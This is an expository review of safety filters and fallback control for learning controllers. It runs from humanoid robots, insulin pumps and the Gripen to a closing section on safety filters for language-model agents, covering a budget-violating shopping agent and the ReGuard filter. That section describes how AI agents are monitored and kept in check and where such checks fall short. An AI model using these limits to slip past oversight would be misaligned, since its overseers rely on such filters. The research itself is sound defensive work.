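The best possible controller for the mass on a line scores −219.4, so training with the filter barely lowers the score there. On the circle task, an agent that never adapted to the filter lost more than half its return. Such an agent keeps proposing actions that the filter changes, and never learns that other proposals would earn more. Safety also dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agent's many unsafe proposals made it harder for the filter to learn.

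The filter is sensitive to its settings, as expected without a proof. With λ at a quarter of its normal maximum, almost every run on the line broke a limit. During normal training, the backup policy takes control in some runs so that the critic can learn from examples of recovery. When training left those runs out, the average share of safe runs on the line fell to 84 per cent and varied widely between training runs.

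#### A humanoid near people

The larger test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering a protected area. In half of the experiment, a push hit the robot at the start of each run. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a simple barrier filter that treats the whole robot as a point sliding across the floor. The table converts their percentages into unsafe runs out of 4,096.

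| Method | Walking: unsafe runs | Return | Pushed: unsafe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 804 | 2,428 | 3,214 | 123 |
| Simple barrier filter, most cautious setting | 2 | 2,094 | 634 | 116 |
| Simple barrier filter, decay rate 1 | 12 | 2,362 | 878 | 117 |
| FAITH | 2 | 2,365 | 596 | 80 |

When the robot was walking, the learned filter kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return with only two unsafe runs. The simple barrier filter did surprisingly well, with the same return and ten more unsafe runs. After a push, the learned filter often let the robot fall away from the protected area. A fall lowers the return but doesn't count as unsafe, since the purpose is to protect people. The difference between 596 and 634 unsafe runs could be due to chance.

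Some of the pushes may have left the robot with no safe action. In the runs where every method failed, the robot entered the protected area least deeply on average with FAITH, though the differences between the methods' averages were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Filters against an opponent

Random pushes are easier for a robot to withstand than an opponent that targets its weaknesses. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated four-legged robots compete to reach each other's touchdown line on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

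Wu and colleagues first extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues to games between two players. Each player has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever the other does. If neither can do better in the filtered game by changing its policy, then neither can do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. This is because a perfect filter passes a safe policy's actions unchanged, so any such improvement would also be possible in the filtered game. The extended theorem doesn't cover opponents who take risks.

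The experiments used a learned filter, trained against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. Nine methods, each trained five times, competed in a tournament where every method played 31,200 games. The agents trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of their games, and the next best method won 56 per cent. The strongest opponent of the filter-trained agents won 11 percentage points more games against them than it lost. For the other methods, this margin was between 54 and 75 points. The tournament included reckless opponents without filters, which the theorem does not cover.

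Even so, about 3,100 of the winning method's games, or one in ten, contained a violation. A perfect filter would have prevented all of them, so the theorem can't explain the wins.

Wu and colleagues also gave the finished filter to agents that had trained without it. The table shows results from a second game, in which one robot attacks and the other defends.

| How the agent learned about safety | Games won | Won with filter added later | Safe games | Safe with filter added later |
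|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Budget (CPO) | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Budget with adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The agents that trained with the filter won 77.5 per cent of these games, and 87.9 per cent of their games were safe. Three of the four other methods won fewer games once they had the filter, and one of those three became no safer. In the symmetric game the late filter made every method safer and raised or lowered its share of wins by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that these agents repeatedly propose unsafe actions and the filter keeps interrupting them, but they don't give an intervention rate that would confirm this.

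### A threshold that adjusts itself

A learned filter makes more mistakes in situations that were rare in its training data, so a threshold that works in the simulator may be too low elsewhere. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold while the system runs.

Before each step, the filter estimates how safe the proposed action is. One step later, it makes a second estimate from the new observation and records how much the first overestimated safety. It allows an action only if the estimate exceeds the required level by a margin large enough to cover most of the recorded errors.

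*Adaptive conformal inference*, a statistical method for data that arrive over time, determines what "most" means. The filter starts with a target error rate α, such as 0.2, and keeps a working rate that determines the size of the allowance. With the settings of the first experiment below, every error larger than the allowance lowers the working rate by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious. Every step without such an error raises it by 0.01. Once the working rate is below zero, the allowance is infinite, so no error can exceed it until the rate recovers. Over a long run, four steps without such an error must offset each step with one, so these errors occur in at most a fifth of all steps. Over 1,000 steps, their share can exceed a fifth by at most about 2 percentage points.

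Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It permits about 200 errors in 1,000 steps and doesn't control when they happen. The filter records an error only when the network's later estimate falls short of its earlier one by more than the allowance, so if both estimates are wrong in the same way, it records no error even as the car heads for an obstacle.

In the first experiment, a simulated car steered past two obstacles using overhead images. Huriot and colleagues made 16 runs of about 600 steps for each method. They counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value fell below the required level, so the figures do not count collisions. Runs averaged 15 unsafe steps without a filter, 1.2 with a fixed-threshold filter and none with an adaptive one. The adaptive filter took control in 3.7 per cent of steps, about twice as often as the fixed one. When they randomly disturbed the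 car's speed and steering, the averages rose to 17.8 without a filter, 3.4 with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one.

The trade-off was very different on a harder task from Safety Gymnasium. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered agent reached 5.9 goals per run, with 287 unsafe steps. The fixed threshold cut the unsafe steps to 140, and the adaptive one, with a target error rate of 0.1, cut them to 20. But with the fixed and adaptive thresholds, the agents reached only 1.2 and 0.8 goals per run, and the fallback policy was in control 44 and 46 per cent of the time.

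The agent had trained without a filter, so the loss of goals fits the pattern in the two previous studies. But Huriot and colleagues didn't train an agent with the filter for comparison, and an overly restrictive filter or a fallback policy that makes no progress would produce the same numbers.

### Trials on real machines

Ben Tearle and co-authors (2021) tested a predictive safety filter on a miniature remote-controlled racing car. The filter kept the car on the track during aggressive driving, both by a person and by a neural network trained to imitate a driver.

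In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) tried a learned filter on an electric test car with a human driver. The oval track had 20 m straights, turns of 12 m radius, and edges 3 m either side of the centreline. The filter used a neural network with eight state variables as its barrier function and took about 3 milliseconds to compute each command.

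Such a network has to be most accurate at the edge of the safe set, but randomly chosen training states rarely lie there. Dallas and colleagues therefore looked for trajectories that barely stay on the track. A car on such a trajectory moves parallel to the edge of the track when it touches it, since at any other angle it would cross. They calculated the trajectories backwards from these points of contact using Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that optimal trajectories must satisfy. Training on the resulting states lowered the failure rate of one small network in simulation from 0.66 to 0.30. Longer training reduced it to 0.08, which is still far too high to certify safety.

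On the real track, the car stayed between the edges while the driver tried to race. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees at the wheels) and cut the requested torque by more than 1,200 newton-metres before the turns. The car slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s. Taking a turn along the centreline at 13.5 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide, whereas 9.7 m/s requires about 8 m/s². The filter therefore had to act on the straight, while the car was still within its limits.

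Dallas and colleagues don't give the number of laps or the share of time in which the filter intervened. For comparison, they simulated one turn with the driver's own commands, and the simulated car left the track. The simulation used the same vehicle model as the filter's training, so it isn't an independent check. Because a person was driving, the trial couldn't show how a learning agent would adapt to the filter.

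Zhang and colleagues ran their humanoid policies on a real Unitree G1, with boxes in place of a person. The robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the boxes after a light push, and fell away from them onto its legs and torso after a strong one. They reported no statistics for these demonstrations and didn't measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

Wu and colleagues' robot played the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten rounds in each role for each method. As attacker, the robot trained with the filter scored in seven rounds and avoided violations in eight. As defender, it held out until time ran out in seven and avoided violations in nine. The next best robot, whose training episodes ended at each violation, succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, and avoided violations in six and eight.

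Ten rounds are too few to separate these two. A robot that is safe in eight rounds out of ten could have a true safety rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The person also moved fastest on average against the filtered robot, so that robot may have faced the harder test. CPO's robot was safe in every round as a defender, but it wandered passively across the field and never stopped the attacker.

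### Switching to a verified controller

The *Simplex architecture* is a cruder way to handle an unverified controller than most filters. Lui Sha and co-authors proposed it in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor leaves the unverified controller in full control until the state reaches the edge of the region from which the safe controller can recover. It then switches to the safe controller instead of computing the nearest safe action.

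The switch must come before the state leaves that region. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is driving at 20 m/s with zero margin, and a monitor checks it every 4 milliseconds. If the monitor waits for one more check, the car travels 8 cm without braking and then hits the wall at 1.1 m/s. With a check every 100 milliseconds, it travels 2 m and hits the wall at 5.7 m/s. The monitor therefore has to predict the next state or use a smaller region.

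Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two such systems. Each runs on a single chip with two isolated virtual machines, one for the neural network and one for the monitor and the safe controller. This isolation prevents a software fault or cyberattack on the network's side from reaching the monitor.

The first system is a rotary pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The safe controller is linear, and its certified region is an ellipsoid in the four state variables. The monitor uses an index that equals 0 at the upright position and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. It switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and back to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, so that control doesn't alternate rapidly between them.

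Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction of the next state because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. They report that the omission never caused a failure in their experiments. They also simulated recoveries from points across the ellipsoid's surface, varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5 per cent, and found no point from which the safe controller failed. They acknowledge that this sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

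In the published example, a strong push drives the pendulum towards instability while the network is in control. The monitor switches to the safe controller, which brings the pendulum back, and the network then resumes control. The monitor also switches if the network's output arrives late, which is a sensible precaution because the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

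The second system is a rover driven along a corridor by a network trained with reinforcement learning. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles. The monitor limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is in the outer zone and 1 m/s when it is in the middle zone, and stops the rover when it is in the innermost. The system has no certified region. Nesti and colleagues set the zones by experiment, because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. To check the front zones, they sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the scanner's cycle of 100 milliseconds, during which the rover covers 30 cm at top speed.

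Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, and the monitor slowed it several times, but it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. The paper shows individual runs like this one and gives no totals. They had kept the side zones narrow to avoid needless stops in a corridor 2 m wide, which they justified by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s. The attack raised that limit to 2 m/s, so this one successful run is the only evidence that the side zones are wide enough at the higher speed.

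## The record of controllers in use

Nesti and colleagues set their rover's stopping zones by trying them out in a corridor. Engineers put most industrial controllers into service in a similar way, by tuning them, testing them and watching them run. The resulting record shows how often the assumptions behind proofs hold on real equipment, which a proof can't show.

### PID at the valves, prediction above it

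The 97 per cent figure for PID given earlier comes from a Honeywell survey of eighteen sites. In *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, Desborough and Miller estimate that the continuous process industries had about three million such controllers around the year 2000 and some 10,000 engineers to look after them, or about 300 controllers per engineer.

Predictive control usually sets the targets for PID loops, which move the valves to reach them. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes the main effect of PID as technical and says the financial gain comes from optimising its targets. An ethylene plant may run 15 to 30 predictive controllers that recalculate every 30 to 60 seconds. According to *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), they typically raise production by $1.5 million to $3 million a year.

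Qin and Badgwell (2003) asked vendors of predictive control software how many applications they had installed by the end of 1999. The total was more than 4,600, twice as many as five years earlier, and two thirds of those that could be classified were in oil refining. The count is rough because each vendor decided what to call an application. A car engine controller might count once even if the manufacturer had sold thousands of copies.

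Samad and colleagues also report a 2018 survey in which the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the 77 members of its industry committee how much impact each method had. Of these, 66 replied. IFAC (2019) gives the fuller results.

| Method | High impact | Low or no impact |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 0% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% |
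| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% |

Lyapunov methods belong mostly to the last three rows, so the methods with the most developed theory score lowest. But these scores are one committee's opinions, and Samad and colleagues suspect that many members hadn't heard of applications outside their own industry. Since 2007, Seagate has shipped billions of disk-drive suspensions whose main feedback controller was designed using robust control, a branch of control theory that accounts for a stated range of model errors.

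### Few models, fewer proofs

None of these surveys counted how many controllers have a formal proof. The closest figure is Desborough and Miller's estimate that models of the dynamics exist for far less than 1 per cent of the processes under PID-type control. Each model cost $250 to $1,000 in engineering time, not counting the disruption of testing a running plant, and normally only predictive control projects justified the expense.

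A loop without a written model could still have had a proof, because the PID theorem of Zhao and colleagues needs three bounds rather than a full model, and an engineer might know those bounds from the physics. The estimate is also about 25 years old. Still, it seems unlikely that many of the three million loops had a certificate, since almost nobody had written down a model of the process they were controlling.

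Every predictive controller uses a model, so a stability proof is at least possible. Yet Qin and Badgwell list "lack of nominal stability" among the limitations of commercial products, meaning that the products did not guarantee stability even with a perfect model. Theorists had already shown how to guarantee it using long horizons and conditions on the end of the plan, but no product made full use of their results.

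Vendors relied on simulation instead. Qin and Badgwell object that nobody can simulate every combination of limits a plant might reach. Twenty inputs, each at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, give 3.5 billion combinations, and the largest application in their survey had 283 inputs. Only Honeywell's software used estimates of the model's error to design the controller.

DMC-plus, a widely used product, approximated what the theory requires by putting a heavy weight on the last planned input, which for a stable process acts roughly like a terminal constraint. If the plan still ended far from the target, the controller switched itself off. A refinery can usually tolerate this because the PID loops underneath keep working and the operators take over, but an aircraft that can't fly without its controller has no such fallback.

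More recent industrial designs still allow for model error. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) combines soft constraints and tightened limits with a correction for the steady-state error that an inaccurate model would otherwise cause.

#### When someone tightens the valve

Popularity isn't evidence of good performance. Desborough and Miller report on 26,000 PID loops that Honeywell assessed from operating data.

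| Rating | Share of loops |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Not controlling | 36% |

The last row contains loops that an operator had switched to manual, and loops whose output was stuck at a limit for more than 30 per cent of the data. Some of these were meant to be idle, such as a bypass used only when the plant starts up. At some sites, as many as 30 per cent of predictive controllers were also out of action, and operators had restricted a similar number so tightly that they could hardly do anything.

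Desborough and Miller describe how maintenance can change a control loop. An environmental team using a gas probe finds a leaking valve and tightens the packing around its stem. The extra friction makes the valve stick. Weeks later, the operator complains that the loop is sluggish and oscillating, and the control engineer has a technician loosen the packing again. A stability proof written before the packing was tightened would not have accounted for the added friction.

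### Insulin can't be taken back

Insulin delivery allows a better comparison of PID with predictive control, because both run in commercial devices and doctors have tested both in randomised trials. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A closed-loop system, often called an artificial pancreas, has a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every 1 to 15 minutes, as *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes.

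The difficulty is much like that of the car and the wall, because injected insulin goes on working for hours and the pump can't remove it. Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose). A level of 180 mg/dL is well above that threshold, but if 3 units more than the body needs have yet to act, glucose is on course to fall to 30 mg/dL.

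The controller's only brake is to stop the pump, and it is a weak one. At a normal background rate of 1 unit an hour, the pump takes an hour to withhold a single unit, and the effect comes later still. A cautious designer would therefore ignore the brake and require

glucose − 50 × (extra insulin still to act) ≥ 70

At 180 mg/dL this permits 2.2 extra units. The rule assumes that the person doesn't exercise and that 50 is the right number, although that number varies between people and from hour to hour. When awake, the person can also eat sugar, which works very well in an emergency.

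#### What the algorithms do

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2016, was the first commercial system to adjust background insulin automatically. Samad and colleagues, who include Medtronic staff, describe its core as PID with several additions. The user enters the carbohydrates in each meal so the controller can act before glucose rises. A model estimates how much insulin is already in the body, and the controller reduces the dose to account for it. The software also updates its gains, models and delivery limits every minute.

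The 670G caps its automatic delivery. The cap matters because glucose can stay high for hours after a large meal while the integral term grows, which is another case of windup. If the pump has run at the maximum for four hours, or at the minimum for two and a half, the system prompts the user for a fingertip blood test and switches to a conservative fixed rate if it doesn't get one. This fallback also protects against a faulty sensor, which would give any controller wrong readings.

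None of the PID theorems described earlier covers this loop, because its gains change during operation, its input can act in only one direction, and each dose takes effect after a long delay.

That delay is also the main argument for predictive control. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* says research shifted towards it because PID responds only after glucose has changed, while a predictive controller can allow for delays in both the sensor and the insulin, and because the predictive model can be fitted to the individual patient. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* also describes PID as weak after meals, but as transparent and robust.

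Tandem's Control-IQ, on the market since early 2020, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It raises or lowers the background insulin rate and stops delivering background insulin if predicted glucose is too low. It can also add a correction dose at most once an hour, giving only 60 per cent of the calculated correction.

### PID and prediction in the same patients

*Randomized Crossover Comparison of Personalized MPC and PID Control Algorithms for the Artificial Pancreas* (Pinsker et al., 2016) tested both methods on the same 20 adults. Each person spent two supervised 27.5-hour sessions under closed-loop control, one with each algorithm, in random order. The sessions included a dinner and a breakfast that were announced to the system, and an unannounced lunch with 65 g of carbohydrate.

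| Measure | Predictive | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 74.4% | 63.7% |
| Mean glucose | 138 mg/dL | 160 mg/dL |
| Mean glucose in the five hours after the unannounced lunch | 181 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL |

The difference in time within range was almost three hours per session. The time spent below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly, so the predictive controller's lower average glucose did not appear to come with more hypoglycaemia, though evidence from only 20 people is limited.

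Each patient used both controllers, so differences between patients can't explain the result, but differences in tuning might. The trial compared one predictive controller with one PID controller, and several of its authors had spent years developing predictive control for insulin. A PID controller with other gains might have done better after lunch, or caused more episodes of low blood sugar.

Pooling other trials doesn't settle which type of controller works better. *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, a meta-analysis, compares each type with conventional insulin therapy. Predictive systems increased time in range by 12.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 15.5), and PID systems increased it by 9.6 points (−3.7 to 22.9). The PID interval includes both no benefit and a larger benefit than the one estimated for predictive control. The comparison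 between the two is also indirect, because the trials involved different patients.

Larger trials tested whole systems. Sue Brown and co-authors (2019) randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. After six months, time in range had risen from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ and was 59 per cent in the other group. Because the trial was randomised, it is reasonable to credit the system with the improvement, but the trial doesn't show how much came from prediction, the correction doses or the limits, which all worked together.

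#### No events in 34 years

Severe hypoglycaemia, in which the person needs someone else's help, is rare enough that such trials can miss it. In the main safety study of the 670G (Bergenstal and co-authors, 2016), 124 people used the system for a total of 12,389 patient-days, or about 34 years, without a case. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only rates above about 9 cases per 100 patient-years. By 2020 more than 200,000 people used the 670G, according to Samad and colleagues. At 9 cases per 100 patient-years, they would have had about 18,000 cases a year.

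A 2022 trial tested another system, the iLet, which starts from the user's weight alone and adapts its doses as it runs. Over 13 weeks, there were 17.7 severe cases per 100 patient-years among its 219 users and 10.8 among 107 people on their usual care. These rates come from only about ten cases and three cases, respectively, and chance could easily produce the difference, so the trial can neither establish nor rule out an increased risk.

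Wider use reveals faults that trials and proofs about the algorithm don't cover. A stability proof, for example, assumes that the pump delivers the commanded dose. In February 2020 the FDA classed a recall of Medtronic's 600-series insulin pumps, including the 670G, as its most serious type. A ring that holds the insulin cartridge in place could break or go missing, and the pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic had received complaints involving 2,175 injuries and one death, although these don't establish that the ring was the cause.

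### What regulators ask for

The FDA approved the 670G as a high-risk device, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. When it authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, it created a separate category for dosing algorithms that work with pumps and sensors from different makers. Manufacturers in this category must supply clinical data that represent the intended users, secure the device's communications, and test whether people can operate it safely. They must also ensure that treatment stays safe if the connection to the sensor or pump is lost, but the rules do not require a Lyapunov function or a safe set.

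In 2008 the FDA agreed that testing a controller on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, could replace animal trials before a study in people. Simulator results can support a move to clinical trials, but a controller can't be approved for sale on those results alone.

A learning controller can change after approval, and a manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. FDA guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices agree on certain changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This suits an agent that engineers retrain and check from time to time, but not one that keeps learning from a patient without anyone checking the changes.

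Samad and colleagues point out that some industries can fix a mistake in a controller later than others. A refinery can keep an engineer on site to retune its one controller, whereas a car or medical device exists in thousands of identical copies, and changing them may take a recall. Certification is also partly why airliners still fly on PID loops with gains that depend on the flight condition, although manufacturers use more advanced methods to design and verify them.

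### Reinforcement learning has barely reached patients

Most research on reinforcement learning for insulin dosing still takes place in simulators, where an agent can cause thousands of simulated cases of hypoglycaemia while it learns. One exception is a hospital trial by Guangyu Wang and co-authors (2023). Their system learned from the records of patients with type 2 diabetes and recommended doses for 16 inpatients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), with no severe hypoglycaemia.

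The trial had no control group, and hospital patients receive regular meals and close attention, so the fall can't be credited to the algorithm alone. Recommending doses to a supervised patient a few times a day is also far easier than running a pump overnight. None of the commercial systems above uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Two crashes of the Gripen

Engineers had a stability analysis for the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, but the aircraft left the conditions under which the analysis was valid. The Gripen is unstable in pitch by design, which makes it agile. Without constant corrections from a computer, its nose would swing up or down faster than a pilot could stop it.

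The first prototype crashed while landing on 2 February 1989, on its sixth flight, after growing oscillations in gusty wind. On 8 August 1993 a production aircraft went out of control during a display over central Stockholm and crashed on the island of Långholmen. Lars Rådeström was the pilot both times and survived both crashes. Nobody on the ground in Stockholm was killed.

The usual stability analysis assumes that control surfaces follow their commands, but the hydraulic actuators that move real surfaces have a maximum speed. Suppose a surface can move at up to 50 degrees per second and its command swings back and forth once a second.

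- If the command swings 5 degrees to either side, the surface needs at most 31 degrees per second and follows it.
- If the command swings 20 degrees to either side, the surface would need 126 degrees per second. It moves at full speed all the time, reaches only 12.5 degrees and lags the command by about 0.14 seconds.

The lag appears only when the commands are large. For comparison, the upright rod under PID control became unstable with a delay of 0.12 seconds. Once an aircraft responds late, the pilot and computer both correct an error that has already changed, and their larger corrections increase the lag. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the computer also contributes to it.

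The Swedish investigators attributed the 1993 crash to the control system's high amplification of the pilot's large, rapid stick movements. The control surfaces reached their speed limit, leaving no stability margin. The manufacturer and the procurement agency had known that such movements could cause growing oscillations, but considered this so unlikely that they didn't warn the pilots.

#### Respect the unstable

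Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, used the Gripen as a warning in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published in 2003. His argument rests on a result by Hendrik Bode. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. For typical loops, the integral of ln S(ω) over all frequencies is fixed. It is zero if the system is stable without control, and π × p if it has one unstable motion that grows at the rate p.

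A controller can therefore suppress disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others, and in an unstable system the amplification must outweigh the suppression. Stein's example is the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its instability grew at a rate of about 6 per second, and its controls were effective up to about 40 radians per second. If the amplification is spread evenly over that range, ln S = 6π/40 = 0.47, or S = 1.6, so even a controller that suppresses nothing has to amplify disturbances by 60 per cent. Any useful suppression at low frequencies increases the amplification at others. Redesigning the controller can't remove this limit, but faster hardware or a less unstable aircraft would ease it.

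Stein also stresses that an unstable system with limited actuators can only be stable locally. A linear analysis would have shown that the rod with the weak motor was stable, but it would not have revealed the 11.5-degree limit. The analysis of the Gripen was likewise correct only for movements that the actuators could follow, and the pilot's commands exceeded what they could do.

After the first crash, Saab revised the control software and tested it on a modified American jet trainer, and the Gripen flew again in May 1990. The revision evidently did not remove the problem. After the second crash, Saab's engineers developed a phase-compensated rate limiter, which makes the surface reverse direction almost as soon as the command does, even if the surface hasn't reached the commanded position. In the example, the surface would still swing only 12.5 degrees to either side, because the actuators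 are no faster, but it would move nearly in step with the command. The surface can end up away from the commanded position, though, so the limiter has to bring the two back together gradually. The limiter is related to the anti-windup corrections used with PID.

### A distillation column in Japan

Policies trained by reinforcement learning have run industrial equipment for long periods. In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, let one operate part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant belonged to JSR at the time and is now part of ENEOS Materials. The agent adjusted valves on a distillation column to keep the product within specification and the liquid levels within range while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa, operators had set the valves by hand because PID and more advanced methods could not do this.

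Yokogawa trained the agent on a simulator and checked its behaviour against past operating data before connecting it. The agent worked through the plant's ordinary control system, which kept its existing safety interlocks. In March 2023, after about a year of operation, ENEOS Materials adopted it permanently. The companies reported that the plant made no off-specification product during the trial and used about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. In late 2025 Yokogawa announced that several agents of the same type were running at a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

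A year of operation exposes the agent to summer and winter, changes in the feed and ordinary wear, a test that a simulator can't replace. The steam figure is weaker evidence because it comes from the companies themselves and compares the agent with manual control by operators who may have been cautious. Nobody ran the column in alternate weeks under the agent and a newly designed predictive controller, which is roughly what Pinsker and co-authors did with insulin. A year without an accident also provides little evidence about accidents that happen once in a hundred years, or about how much the interlocks contributed.

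### A fighter that can switch the agent off

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft and test new flight software. Agents trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in December 2022, under a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

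Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control at any time. The aircraft can also disengage experimental software that exceeds preset limits and return to the standard F-16 controls. This is the Simplex idea, with a fallback controller that has been in service for decades. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

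The programme made 21 flights up to that point. Even if none of them had needed an intervention, the true rate of interventions could still be as high as one flight in eight. The evidence is weaker still because engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between flights, so the flights weren't repeated tests of one controller. DARPA has since started a follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, for combat beyond visual range, and the Air Force has planned a new radar for the X-62A so that it can take part. At those distances the agent has to act on uncertain sensor data about aircraft that nobody on board can see, so a safety pilot will find it harder to judge when to take over.

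## Certificates for language-model agents

The agents in the X-62A issued flight commands, and engineers knew from the aircraft's equations of motion roughly what each command would do. A language-model agent works in text. It takes a goal in plain language and makes a *tool call*, such as reading a file or buying something, then reads the result and chooses the next call until it has finished. There are no equations of motion for a shop or a file system, but several research groups have tried to build safe sets and safety filters for these agents.

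### The model as the controller

The parts of the feedback loop carry over as follows.

| | Car and wall | Shopping agent | File-system agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Driver or policy | Language model | Language model |
| Action | Pedal position | Click on a web page | Tool call |
| State | Distance and speed | Items in the cart, clicks left | Permissions held, approval received |
| States to avoid | Contact with the wall | Over budget at checkout | Irreversible damage |

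*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives a shopping example that works much like the car and the wall. A cart holds seven items costing $469.89 in total, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95. It could still have met the budget then, for instance by keeping the items at $14.47 and $34.00.

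The agent then removed the $14.47 item. With two removals left, the cheapest pair it could keep cost $50.99, so it was certain to exceed the budget by at least 99 cents. The removal looked harmless because the cart was far over budget. The agent went on to check out at $118.98.

### Why the two fields might need each other

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that control engineering and AI safety have complementary strengths. Control engineers can work out which actions make a later failure unavoidable, but they describe the world by hand and use rigid models of people. Language models can represent almost any situation, including how people tend to behave, but AI developers lack a mature method for analysing what happens over many rounds of action and response.

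In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. No reply is dangerous by itself, but the chatbot has to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child picks one, just as a car has to brake before it reaches a wall.

Bajcsy and Fisac also separate people's values from their needs. Values belong in the objective that the AI system maximises, while needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, are constraints that must hold at all times.

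The paper proves that the system never enters the failure set if the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback policy can keep the system safe, the starting state passes the filter's check, and people behave within stated bounds. However, it defines the failure set as the internal states in which the AI system judges that a failure may have occurred. It uses this definition because a chatbot often can't observe the harm it does, but this means that a system can satisfy the theorem while causing harm it never notices.

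Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, because learned models are approximate and the size of their error is hard to determine. Even a high-confidence statistical assurance does not rule out rare disasters.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

Most guardrails for language models classify a request or an answer as harmful and block it. Pandya and colleagues argue that blocking can be dangerous too. For example, if an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output causes the crash.

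Their alternative, ReGuard, is a safety filter with a learned value function and a fallback policy, like the value-based filter for the simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. ReGuard defines the safe set in the language model's *internal representation*, the numbers into which the model converts the text it reads. An internal state is safe if some sequence of outputs would avoid failure in the outside world from then on. The designer measures distance from failure in the world, such as in metres to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in the budget, so the wording of the output doesn't matter by itself.

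In the driving test this representation consists of almost 380,000 numbers, far too many for a reachability grid, so Pandya and colleagues use reinforcement learning in a simulator. For each action, the network learns to predict

(1 − γ) × next margin + γ × min(next margin, best value from the next state)

where the margin is the distance from failure and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Like the value in reachability, this one tracks the closest approach to failure. The network is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping, each on a single graphics card.

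In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, right or straight on.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar guardrail that received the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
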